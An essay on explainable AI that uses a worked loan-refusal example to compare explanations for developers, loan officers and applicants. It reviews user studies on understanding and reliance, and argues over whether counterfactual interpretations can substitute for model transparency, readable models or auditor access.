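*Meaningful Models* (Condry, 2016) describes the screens that non-experts use as a translation between the model's output and the person, and recommends familiar formats. But a format familiar to a loan officer may not be familiar to an applicant. Lack of subject knowledge can also lead people to misuse an explanation they have understood. In a study of 16 university students, *Transferable XAI* (2026) found that people who had learned how an AI system made predictions in one subject applied the explanation to another. One student multiplied the attributes of a new case by the factors from the old subject, although the new subject had different factors. Another said it would have helped to know what causes heart disease.

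### Gist and verbatim detail

*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses a psychological theory called fuzzy-trace theory to explain why readers need different things. The theory holds that people store information in several forms at once, including a verbatim form that keeps the exact words or numbers and a gist that keeps the basic meaning. A forecast might give a 6.1342% chance of rain, but someone deciding whether to go to the beach is more likely to think "almost no chance" or "some chance".

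People prefer to decide using the least precise information that still distinguishes their options. Someone choosing between two lenders might first ask whether each would approve the loan. If both would, the person would then ask which loan costs more. The exact repayments matter only if that doesn't settle the choice.

Broniatowski distinguishes an explanation, which is a detailed description of how a system produced its output, from an interpretation, which is an account of what the output means for a person's purposes. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow. The interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. This idea of interpretation is narrower than that of Montavon and colleagues, which includes a picture of a typical boat even though the picture doesn't help anyone decide what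 to do.

Broniatowski cites research showing that experts rely on gist more than novices do, at least in their own field, because they know which details to ignore. NASA engineers, for example, sort decisions about cargo launches into "costly" and "costless". A doctor may know that a patient has only a 5% to 10% chance of a bacterial infection and still prescribe antibiotics, reasoning that it's better to be safe than sorry.

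Expertise also changes the gist a person takes from a result. Suppose a classifier that sorts accounts into malicious and harmless is right 26.7% of the time. A novice comparing classifiers would probably rank it last, but a computer scientist would notice that reversing every answer makes it right 73.3% of the time.

But an expert's gist can be wrong, as another of Broniatowski's examples unintentionally shows. An imaginary classifier has perfect precision, meaning that every account it flags is malicious. The expert in the example finds this "too good to be true", suspects that the classifier flags hardly anything, and picks another one. Perfect precision was a good reason to check the software, but a poor reason to reject the classifier, which catches about 72% of the malicious accounts according to Broniatowski's own table. The classifier the expert chose has lower precision and catches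 fewer malicious accounts.

Most of the evidence for the theory comes from experiments on how people understand numbers, risks and stories. Broniatowski describes the data on his distinction between interpretation and explanation as preliminary. He also points out that people differ in mathematical ability and in how much they enjoy mental effort, so no single measure of interpretability could apply to everyone.

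### One refusal, written three times

The refused applicant has an income of 2 thousand a month, two missed payments and five years at the same address. The lender could describe the refusal to its developer like this:

> For the input (2, 2, 5), the logistic regression adds contributions of +2 from income, −3 from missed payments and +1 from years at address to a constant of −1. The resulting score is −1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.27. Approval requires a score of at least 0.

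This is close to the verbatim form. It lets the developer check the arithmetic and work out the result for any other applicant. It leaves out what the numbers mean in anyone's life and what the applicant could do next.

The version for the loan officer could be:

> The applicant has missed two payments, and an income of 2,000 a month is too low to make up for them. Five years at the same address helped, but not enough. With the same record and address, an income of 3,000 would have been enough.

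This drops the weights, the constant and the probability. The loan officer can see how the three facts compare and discuss them with the applicant, but can't calculate the result for someone with one missed payment and two years at their address.

The applicant could receive a shorter letter:

> We refused your loan because you have missed two payments. We would have approved it if you had missed only one.

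The second sentence is correct, because with one missed payment the applicant would score 0.5. But the letter leaves out income and address, which can make up for missed payments. If the applicant warns a friend with two missed payments not to apply, the friend may miss out on a loan. With an income of 5 thousand and five years at the same address, the friend would score 2. "You have missed too many payments for someone on your income" would be as short as the first sentence and would prevent this mistake.

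Every claim in the three versions is true of the formula, but the versions would reveal different faults. If someone had typed the weight for missed payments as 15 instead of 1.5, the developer would see the error immediately, while the applicant's letter would give the same reason as before. If the lender's records were wrong and the applicant had missed only one payment, the developer's version would still look consistent, but the applicant would notice the mistake. Someone with no expertise in models or lending can still know the facts of their own case better than anyone else.

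### Satisfaction, understanding and reliance

Researchers can test explanations on people in several ways, which often give conflicting results. The lender could measure satisfaction by asking applicants whether they found the letter clear. To test understanding, it could ask them to predict whether a neighbour with the same record but a higher income would get a loan. To test whether loan officers rely on the model correctly, it could slip some faulty records into their files and check whether the officers overrule the model on those applicants and follow it when its recommendation is sound.

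*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) divides studies of non-experts into those that measure how well people perform a task, whether they know when to trust a model, and how they rate their own understanding and trust. It cites a survey that found inconsistent results across these kinds of measures. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that many of the inconsistencies arise because participants' knowledge varies from study to study. Most studies recruit non-experts, often through crowdsourcing websites, and most ask people to rate their own knowledge instead of testing it.

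Recruiting experts as well as novices doesn't solve the problem if the study only measures opinions, because a satisfied user might still follow the model when it is wrong. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), for example, ten novices and ten experts produced and read explanation charts in a tool that requires no programming. The study aimed to assess the tool's usability and the participants' satisfaction with the explanations.

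### When people can see the formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) measured understanding and reliance separately in four experiments with 3,800 laypeople. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, the same kind of formula as the lender's. One version used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the researchers arranged for both versions to make the same predictions on nearly all of them.

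For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were clearly the best at guessing its predictions. Judging by the test statistic, their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations lower, a large effect.

This better understanding did not help people rely on the model better. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the simple model's weights followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its weights hidden. They would have benefited from following the model, because its predictions were more accurate than their own estimates. They reported slightly more confidence in it, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant when the researchers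 repeated the experiment.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the model's weights could see that the bathrooms added $1.05 million, yet they corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't see the weights. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second, which had 750 participants and used lower prices.

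In the third experiment, 1,000 people gave an estimate before they saw the model and another one afterwards. This let the researchers calculate how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The simple model with visible weights and the complex one with hidden weights had about the same influence. But people who saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments, possibly because they had already looked closely at each apartment.

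The researchers thought people had been so busy with the details of the model that they overlooked the details of the apartment. In the fourth experiment, they tested this by warning some people that an apartment had an unusual layout. With the warning, the harm from seeing the weights essentially disappeared, which supports their explanation. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices.

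The warning worked much like a gist in Broniatowski's sense, because it gave people the one fact about the apartment that mattered and nothing more about the model. The finding about mistakes rests largely on a single invented apartment, and the results for a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms were more mixed. The finding is good evidence that visible weights don't automatically help laypeople catch errors, but weaker evidence that visible weights usually do harm.

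### Data scientists and their charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant had a printed tutorial and one of two widely used tools, either SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features, or a readable kind of model that adds up one curve per feature.

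The researchers built six common problems into the task and asked a question about each. They gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| The data came from 1994 | 10 |
| Twenty errors were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| An average age, 38, replaced the real age of some high earners | 4 |
| Two features recorded the same education | 3 |
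| The bands for weekly working hours were arbitrary | 3 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 |

Kaur and colleagues report that the participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average (the counts in the table give 2.6). Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The false ages produced a spike in predicted income at age 38. One participant saw the spike and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the same faulty data, got the same answer and said that nothing was wrong.

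A survey of 197 people with machine learning experience found that few could correctly explain what the charts showed. Every chart had an axis for a score, such as the SHAP value. Only 5.6% could accurately describe this axis in the charts of single predictions, and only 1.9% could do so for each of the other two types of chart. About half did not understand the axis at all, and many of them thought it showed the model's prediction.

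The researchers gave about half of the participants nonsensical charts that showed the least important features as the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they were just as confident that the explanations were reasonable, and they rated the model no less ready for use. About two thirds of all participants gave the model a high rating for readiness.

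People with more experience read values off the charts more accurately and were less willing to put the model into use. People who felt they understood the charts also tended to read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49). More experienced people tended to be less confident that the model was reasonable, but this link was weaker (−0.27). The researchers had not planned either analysis in advance. Reading a chart accurately also doesn't necessarily show understanding, because a person can correctly pick out the third-longest bar without knowing what its length measures.

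People who used the readable models read their charts better than people who used SHAP, and were more suspicious of the model when the charts were nonsense. This favours building models to be readable, although even these users mostly failed to describe the score axis.

### The same robots, two audiences

Kaur and colleagues studied only people with some technical background. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 people who knew nothing about programming or AI. Both groups watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded explorers. All three robots made the same moves and differed only in how they explained them.

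One robot gave reasons for its moves in ordinary sentences. Another only announced its moves, for example "I will move right". A third displayed a list of unlabelled numbers, which were Q-values, the software's estimates of how much future reward each possible move would bring. The robot prefers moves with higher Q-values, but a person can't tell from the values why those moves are better.

Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including how understandable and intelligent they seemed. Overall, both groups preferred the robot that gave reasons. Its odds of a higher rank were 5.5 times those of the robot that announced its moves, and that robot's odds were 2.7 times those of the robot with numbers.

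The groups disagreed about the other two robots. People without an AI background had about twice the odds of ranking the announcing robot higher, while the AI students had about 2.2 times the odds of ranking the numerical robot higher. The students found the numbers harder to understand than the plain announcements, but judged the numerical robot more intelligent.

Their written comments explain why. Many students assumed that numbers meant a sound method behind the moves, and that they could use the numbers to repair the robot if it failed. Very few worked out what the numbers were, although all the students had recently taken exams on the technique that produced them. Some people in the other group also took numbers as a sign of intelligence, but for the opposite reason. One wrote that they "deemed it to be intelligent" because they couldn't understand the robot's output.

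Both groups were wrong to trust the numerical robot more than the other two, since all three acted identically. Technical training changed the reason for this mistake more than it prevented it: the AI students thought they might be able to use the numbers, while the other group thought the numbers were too advanced for them.

Ehsan and colleagues produced the most popular robot's reasons with a language system designed to write what a person might have been thinking while making the same moves. The sentences were plausible, but they didn't come from the calculation that chose the moves. The numbers, which were the least popular overall, did. A vote among readers, expert or not, would have selected the explanation with less connection to the model.

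The study measured only opinions, and participants never had to decide when to overrule a robot. Besides differing in AI knowledge, the groups were recruited from different places, one from a single university and the other from a crowdsourcing website, though they had similar ages and levels of education.

### Charts with a written narrative

Language models can now describe a chart in ordinary sentences, which might be what lay readers need. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested this with 128 people recruited online, excluding anyone with a doctorate. Each participant rated seven explanations, including a SHAP chart about product quality and a heatmap of a faulty circuit board. They saw each one twice, once alone and once beside a text by GPT-5.6 Sol that described what the model being explained was for, how to read the chart and what this chart showed.

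After each chart, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I understand how the model works" from 1 to 5. A smaller 2025 trial with 63 people used texts from GPT-4o, an older model.

| Rating | Chart alone | Chart with text | Change | Change in the 2025 trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | +0.35 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the prediction | 3.76 | 4.01 | +0.26 | +0.30 |

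These improvements are modest, at about 0.47 and 0.39 standard deviations of the individual changes. Ratings of understanding rose for all seven charts, most for the circuit board (+0.53). People who seldom used explanation tools gained more than frequent users. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed every attention and honesty check, but their results were almost the same as for the full group.

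The texts made people feel they understood more, but the experiment didn't test whether they actually did, because nobody had to predict what a model would do or decide whether a prediction was wrong. People who saw only a chart got no instructions for reading it, so a short caption written by a person might have worked just as well as the language model's text.

The texts may also have raised trust for reasons unrelated to understanding. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol to include any relevant improvements in accuracy, so participants read beside the circuit board that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That would give even someone who ignored the heatmap a reason to trust the system. The same text included a warning that the heatmap showed where the model had found something unusual, but not what kind of defect it was.

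The rise in perceived understanding statistically accounted for nearly all of the rise in trust. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't establish causation. The same people gave both ratings in one sitting, so a generally good impression of the text could have raised both.

Participants with higher degrees showed larger increases in trust than less educated participants, but not larger increases in perceived understanding. This was one of several exploratory comparisons, so it needs to be replicated. Participants' descriptions of their own experience are also doubtful, because 59% said they used explanation tools at least once a week, which seems very high for an online panel. Some may have been thinking of ordinary chatbots.

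### Simpler models and simpler descriptions

The apartment experiments give some support to simplification, since people learned to predict the two-feature model. But that model's whole formula was two weights and a constant, so people who learned these had learned the model. A narrative about a large network simplifies only the description. Readers may understand every sentence of it and still know little about the network, and they may feel as satisfied as if they had learned the model itself.

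Simplifying the model itself can close the gap. When only the description is simpler, the studies give better evidence that people feel they understand than that they do. Even a simple model, though, didn't help people decide when to follow it. *Sensible AI* (2022) cites evidence that explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI system's output whether or not it is correct, which would be a bad result even if people liked the explanations.

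Giving lay readers the full detail can also cause problems. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes a study of 100 people in which longer explanations slowed them down and left them less satisfied. People in the apartment experiments also did worst when they could see eight weights. It might be better to keep the description short and choose its contents to suit the decision the reader has to make, as in the warning about unusual apartments.

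Domain experts seem to benefit most clearly when they can check an explanation against the thing it describes. Truss and colleagues cite experiments in which heatmaps improved the work of experts who inspected products for defects or read medical images. An inspector can look at the marked part of a circuit board and see whether it is faulty, without knowing how the network works. An untrained person could find the same spot but wouldn't know what a fault looks like.

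Truss and colleagues also cite a case in which an AI system gave correct advice with incorrect explanations, and people picked up faulty ways of reasoning that they kept using after the system was gone. A loan officer who read every day that the model refuses people "because of missed payments" might in time forget that income can make up for them, and start refusing applicants whom the model would have approved.

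## Whether interpretation can stand in for transparency

The letter to the refused applicant gave a true reason and accurately described what would have changed the result, but it left out the lender's formula. The applicant may not miss the formula, but a regulator who suspects the lender of treating some people unfairly probably would. Whether a good interpretation can make up for the missing formula depends partly on which of several meanings of "transparency" people have in mind.

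### Senses of transparency

Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person could take an input and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency is about the training procedure, for example whether someone can prove that it will settle on a single solution. The lender's formula has all three. A linear model with thousands of features could still have algorithmic transparency, but nobody could work through it, and a compact neural network might be easier to follow. Even an intuitive weight needs careful interpretation. Lipton notes that the weight for vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes features such as old age.

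Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* divides transparency into three kinds: transparency of the algorithm, of the code and of the run. Someone can know which algorithm a program carries out without knowing how the code does it. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same model in two standard software packages and found coding errors only because the results differed. Someone can also know the algorithm and the code without knowing what happened during a particular run. Cosmic rays sometimes corrupt the data in balloon-borne telescopes, and nobody could discover that by reading the program. If the lender's records list a missed payment that never happened, the formula and the code are both fine, and only someone who sees the actual input can find the mistake.

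Creel's analysis leaves out deliberate secrecy, which is what many people have in mind when they call for transparency. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes models that are too complicated to understand from models that a company keeps secret. Models are often both, but they don't have to be. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is secret, yet its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company published it.

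An organisation can also disclose or withhold facts about how it made a model and how it uses the model. These facts may not be in the model itself. Creel gives the example of risk scores that count earlier arrests. If police arrest one group more often than another for the same crimes, the scores reflect that difference. A reader couldn't discover this from the algorithm or the code, and would have to know how the police collected the data.

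### Four models

Four cases show how far these kinds of transparency can come apart.

Anyone can download the weights of an open model such as Kimi K3, so the first case, published weights without an explanation, is common. An expert with a network's weights can trace every neuron's response to an input but, as Creel argues, still may not know why the network gave that answer or how much each neuron contributed. *Seeing without knowing* criticises the habit of assuming that people who can see a system can also understand and govern it.

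The second case is a secret model with good explanations, such as the lender's formula if the lender publishes nothing but writes honest letters.

The third is a short public rule list. Rudin gives one that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years of release:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
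3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida. On the same data, they were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

COMPAS comes close to the fourth case, a secret model without an explanation. It doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to do that themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

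| Model | Can a person work through it? | Can outsiders test it? | What an affected person learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights of a large network | No | Yes, with skill and computing power | Very little |
| Secret model with good explanations | No | Only through the answers its owner gives | What mattered and what would change the result |
| Short public rule list | Yes | Yes | The whole rule |
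| Secret model without explanations | No | No | The result |

The rule list does best in every column, but it isn't fully transparent, because it contains nothing about how the police made the arrests it was fitted to. Choosing between the first two models is harder, because the published network is more transparent in the sense of disclosure, while the secret model with explanations is more useful to the person it has refused. Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that some people treat transparency as a property of a system, while others think it depends on what people are in a position to know. On the second view, publishing the weights of a large network does little to make it transparent to most people.

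### The argument for substitution

The case for letting an interpretation replace transparency has three premises:

1. People affected by a decision need to understand it, to contest it if it is wrong, and to know what they could change to get a different result.
2. An interpretation can meet these needs without disclosing the model.
3. Disclosing the model would not meet them.

If all three premises are true, affected people lose nothing important when they get an interpretation and the model stays secret. The three needs come from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which also supplies most of the support for the other premises. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell don't go quite as far as the conclusion, since they accept that some purposes, such as checking a system for racial bias, require more than their method can provide.

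The third premise is convincing for large networks, since Wachter and colleagues found it hard to convey how even a network with 40 neurons works. It is false for the rule list, because anyone who reads the four lines can work out their own result and see what would change it. Even for large networks, though, the premise is incomplete. An applicant can't do much with a file of weights, but a journalist or a debt charity could use it to give applicants explanations that don't depend on the lender's goodwill.

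### Three ways to get the loan

The second premise depends on whether any interpretation meets all three needs. Wachter and colleagues propose the counterfactual explanation. In their example, a lender tells someone with an income of £30,000 that they would have got the loan if their income had been £45,000.

To find one, the software looks for an altered input x′ that gets the desired score y′ and stays as close as possible to the real input x. It minimises

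λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model and d measures the distance between the two inputs. The software increases λ until the score is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues suggest the distance

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, which measures how much feature k usually varies from person to person. The same change therefore counts for less in a feature that varies more. This distance also tends to produce explanations that change only one or two features.

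For the refused applicant, three single changes would lead to approval. The rival lender's network would also approve the applicant after any of them:

| Change | Lender's score | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 |
| One missed payment instead of two | 0.5 | 1 |
| An income of 3 instead of 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten years at the address instead of five | 0 | 0 |

The other applicants determine which change counts as the smallest. Suppose the MAD is 0.5 for income, 1 for missed payments and 4 for years at the address. The distances are 2 for income, 1 for the missed payment and 1.25 for the address, so the lender would mention the missed payment. If incomes varied more, with a MAD of 2, the distance for income would fall to 0.5 and the lender would mention income instead, even though the formula and the applicant are the same.

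The software can also propose impossible changes. For the lender's formula, the smallest sufficient reduction would leave the applicant with one and a third missed payments. Wachter and colleagues had this problem when they trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. With a poorly chosen distance measure, the suggested earlier grades included −1.6 and 8.4. Their preferred measure, with race restricted to the two values in the data, gave sensible results. For three of five students it changed only the exam score. For the other two, who were black, it also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

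The changes are useful for different purposes. The applicant can't undo a missed payment but can check whether the lender recorded it correctly, and can aim for an income of 3. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals because the smallest change may be one the person can't make.

They also warn that changing one thing in real life may change another. If the applicant moves to a new town for a job that pays 3 thousand a month, their years at the address fall to zero and their score is 3 − 3 + 0 − 1 = −1. The lender would refuse them again, although every counterfactual it gave was true. The lender might also have replaced its model by then. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the lender could promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a certain period.

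So counterfactuals meet the applicant's three needs quite well, but they describe the model much less well. The two lenders in the table could send the applicant identical letters even though their models treat other people differently. Someone with no income, no missed payments and a brand-new address scores −1 with the first lender and 0 with the rival, so only the rival would give them a loan. A regulator would want to know that, and nobody could learn it from the applicant's letter.

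### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin mainly objects to the second premise. If an explanation matched a model perfectly, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and people can't tell which cases those are.

An interpretation can also match a model's results but misdescribe how the model reaches them. COMPAS gives black defendants higher scores on average. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, and COMPAS seems to use at least one of them in a way that a linear model can't capture. A linear model could therefore predict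 the scores well from race even if COMPAS calculated them from other facts.

The objection is strong against methods that build a second model to imitate the first. But an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. "With an income of 3, you would have got the loan" covers only one alternative, but it is exactly true because the lender found it by running the real formula. Rudin accepts that counterfactuals can help people who want to reverse a decision, but objects that the best counterfactual is the one that is easiest for the person to act on, and the lender doesn't know which that is. One applicant might find it easier to save money and another to find a better job. Applicants may not know themselves until they try. A longer list of options would help, although it would also reveal more of the model.

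More seriously, an explanation can be true and still serve the interests of whoever chose it. The lender could hide its emphasis on years at an address from a suspicious regulator. If a change in missed payments or income alone would have been enough to change a decision, the letter could mention only that. Each letter would be accurate, but few applicants would learn that their time at an address counted. The law students' explanations mentioned race only because the researchers used whatever the software found. A law school that wanted to avoid mentioning race could have searched only for a change in the exam score.

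*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* compares this with human institutions, where praise for applicants' "leadership" or "originality" has sometimes disguised racial or gender discrimination. Wachter and colleagues favour a reasonable limit on the number of counterfactuals, because unlimited answers could reveal trade secrets or help people game the model. But a lender that has to give fewer explanations has more freedom to choose convenient ones.

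### Using a readable model instead

Rudin would avoid these problems by using readable models, which need no separate explanation. That only works if they are accurate enough, and Rudin gives a theoretical reason to expect accurate readable models in many fields:

1. A limited amount of data usually can't single out one best model, so many different models are almost equally accurate.
2. If there are many such models and they differ enough, simple functions can probably approximate some of them well.
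3. So at least one accurate model is probably simple enough to read.

The set of nearly equally accurate models is called the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The argument makes readable models likely but doesn't guarantee them, as Rudin acknowledges. Its second step depends on how large and varied the set is, which people can only determine problem by problem.

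There is some practical evidence that readable models can perform as well as opaque ones. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. One team instead entered a readable model, which performed as well as the opaque ones and won a prize. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1%. Reading the results to find and correct errors in the data brought larger gains. But boosted trees, which are opaque, clearly beat logistic regression on the Taiwanese loan data.

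Readable models can take more effort to find. CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, each extra rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so the program uses mathematical shortcuts to eliminate most of them. It solved the Broward County problem in under a minute.

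Clerical errors are also less likely with a short model. Rudin notes that if staff make a mistake in 1% of the entries, most forms with 130 entries will contain at least one. If the mistakes are independent, the share is about 73% (1 − 0.99^130), compared with about 3% for a rule list that needs only age, sex and prior offences. Explaining the long model's reasoning would not reduce the number of mistakes in its input, though it might help someone notice them.

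Rudin suggests forbidding opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would only require organisations to report how well readable models do on the same task. This seems hard to object to, since it would at least show how much accuracy people were getting in return for the lost transparency.

The best reply to Rudin is that for some tasks nobody has a readable model. Rudin's answer for images is a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training pictures and adds up the similarities. For example, it might compare a bird's throat with the throat of a clay-colored sparrow. The network is about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was adapted from. Its decisions are actually based on these comparisons, which is a clear advantage over a heatmap. But the network also learns its own measure of similarity,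 so a person can see that two throats count as similar but not why.

A language model that writes programs or answers questions on any subject has no equivalent of a four-line rule list. Lipton cautions that some arguments against opaque models would rule out any model that matched or surpassed people on complex tasks. Rudin's argument is therefore strongest for decisions like the lender's, which depend on a few meaningful facts and seriously affect someone's life. People also demand explanations most often for these decisions.

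### Was the decision wrong?

Applicants may also want to prove that the lender made a mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that ordinary explanations are poor evidence of one. They distinguish recourse, where a person accepts the decision and tries to change their circumstances, from contestation, where the person thinks the decision was wrong. Counterfactuals were mostly meant to help with both but may be much better for recourse.

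Suppose someone with two missed payments and five years at their address earns 2,990 a month. Their score is −0.01 and the lender refuses them. The counterfactual explanation is that they would have been approved if they earned 3,000. That seems absurd, since two people whose incomes differ by 10 a month should surely get the same decision. If so, the lender made a mistake about one of them, but the explanation doesn't show whether it was too strict with the person earning 2,990 or too generous to the person earning 3,000.

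It may not even prove that, because a lender can have a good reason to treat similar people differently, for example if one is 17 and the other has just turned 18. Freiesleben and colleagues prove related results for LIME and for another popular method that lists conditions under which the decision usually stays the same. With each method, a conflict between the explanation and common sense can reveal an error near the person's case without showing that the decision about that person was wrong.

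They propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. The first is that equally good models disagree about the person. Suppose the lender could have trained 100 models that its data supported equally well, and 30 would approve the applicant while 70 would refuse. Either the 30 or the 70 are wrong, so a model picked at random from the 100 has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant.

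This is a good reason for the lender to look again, but it doesn't establish that the refusal was a mistake. If refusal is correct, the lender happened to pick one of the 70 models that got it right. Rudin uses the same fact, that many models are about equally accurate, to argue that experts are free to choose a readable one. But it also means that the lender's choice of model may have decided the applicant's result.

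The second kind of evidence is a wrong input. If the applicant can prove that they missed only one payment, and the model would approve them with the corrected record, the lender can hardly defend the refusal without doubting its own model. The third is evidence that the model doesn't consider, such as proof that the applicant missed both payments because their bank mislaid a standing order. The refusal might be reasonable given the three facts in the formula, but not once this fourth is included. Freiesleben and colleagues show that, for ideal models, taking more evidence into account never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. In practice the lender's formula can't score a mislaid standing order, so the applicant would have to persuade a member of staff.

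The paper's title is fair, since an explanation alone seldom proves a mistake. But the disagreement with Wachter and colleagues is smaller than it looks. They want counterfactuals to direct people to the records that mattered, so that people can check those instead of all their data. An applicant who is told "You would have been approved with one missed payment" knows which bank statement to look for and what the model would do once the lender corrected its record, so the counterfactual and the bank statement together make a good case.

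Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to try a limited number of other inputs and see the results. Like their other proposals, this doesn't require the lender to publish its model. Their argument therefore counts against relying on explanations alone, but it gives applicants little reason to prefer disclosure. They admit that their approach works best when both sides want the correct decision. A lender that only wants fewer complaints may not volunteer evidence that helps people complain.

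### Are people any more transparent?

Defenders of opaque models often reply that human experts are opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, point out that people can give reasons for their decisions but are often mistaken about what influenced them. They quote a researcher who thinks that a human credit checker is more likely to give a loan to a well-dressed young applicant than to a scruffy one. A credit checker influenced in this way would probably give some other reason, and might sincerely believe it.

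Zerilli and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't demand more from a model than from a person. People usually justify a decision with a few sentences about the factors that mattered most, without describing what happened in their brains. A longer and more technical account may be harder to use. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of a model's decisions, but they think the explanation should resemble the reasons people give each other, which is roughly what the applicant's letter provides.

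Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that models can be as transparent as people, but denies that this is enough, because what matters is what the hidden part might contain. People have a good idea of what can go wrong with human thinking, since it evolved slowly and is similar from person to person. Models change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals, so a model could give reasons as plausible as a person's while its hidden workings led to a kind of discrimination that nobody had thought to look for. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard and describe two kinds of situations that call for one.

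Hill is too generous in calling human opacity safe, since prejudice in lending is old and common. But Hill's main point holds, and two further reasons support a higher standard for models. A prejudiced loan officer affects only the people who come to that officer, and they might do better with a colleague, while a model applies the same mistake to every applicant. A model is also much easier to test, because a regulator can submit the same application twice with only the address changed, whereas a loan officer might remember the first one.

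The comparison with people also leaves out outside review, which Zerilli and colleagues themselves describe. Higher courts can review the decisions of courts and officials, and the reasons given for those decisions are useful partly because they allow someone to appeal. If models should meet the same standard as people, then somebody other than the model's owner should be able to examine their decisions too.

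### Access for auditors

Someone outside the company could have full access to the model while the public receives only interpretations. This would avoid several common objections to publishing everything. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* lists the loss of privacy if the data become public, the risk that people will game the model, the loss of a company's competitive advantage, and the limited benefit of publishing a model too complicated to understand.

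People disagree about how serious the second of these is. Rudin argues that a well-designed score should be hard to game, because the actions that improve it should also make someone more creditworthy. The lender's formula partly meets this standard, since the obvious way to avoid missed payments is to pay on time. Real credit scores don't always meet it. Lipton notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people can improve their debt ratio by requesting a higher credit limit while spending the same amount. An auditor can see such weaknesses without the lender making them public.

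An auditor could also find what individual letters leave out. An auditor who ran both lenders' models on many imaginary applicants would soon discover that the rival lends to people with no income. The auditor could compare the decisions with the letters to check whether the first lender ever mentions addresses and, with access to the data, could ask where the payment records came from and how often they were wrong.

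This arrangement gives the applicant a short explanation without requiring the lender to publish its formula. But it doesn't really support the claim that interpretation can replace transparency. The applicant can reasonably accept the letter only because an outsider can examine the model behind it. If no outsider had access, the applicant would have to trust the lender both to run the model properly and to choose the explanation fairly.

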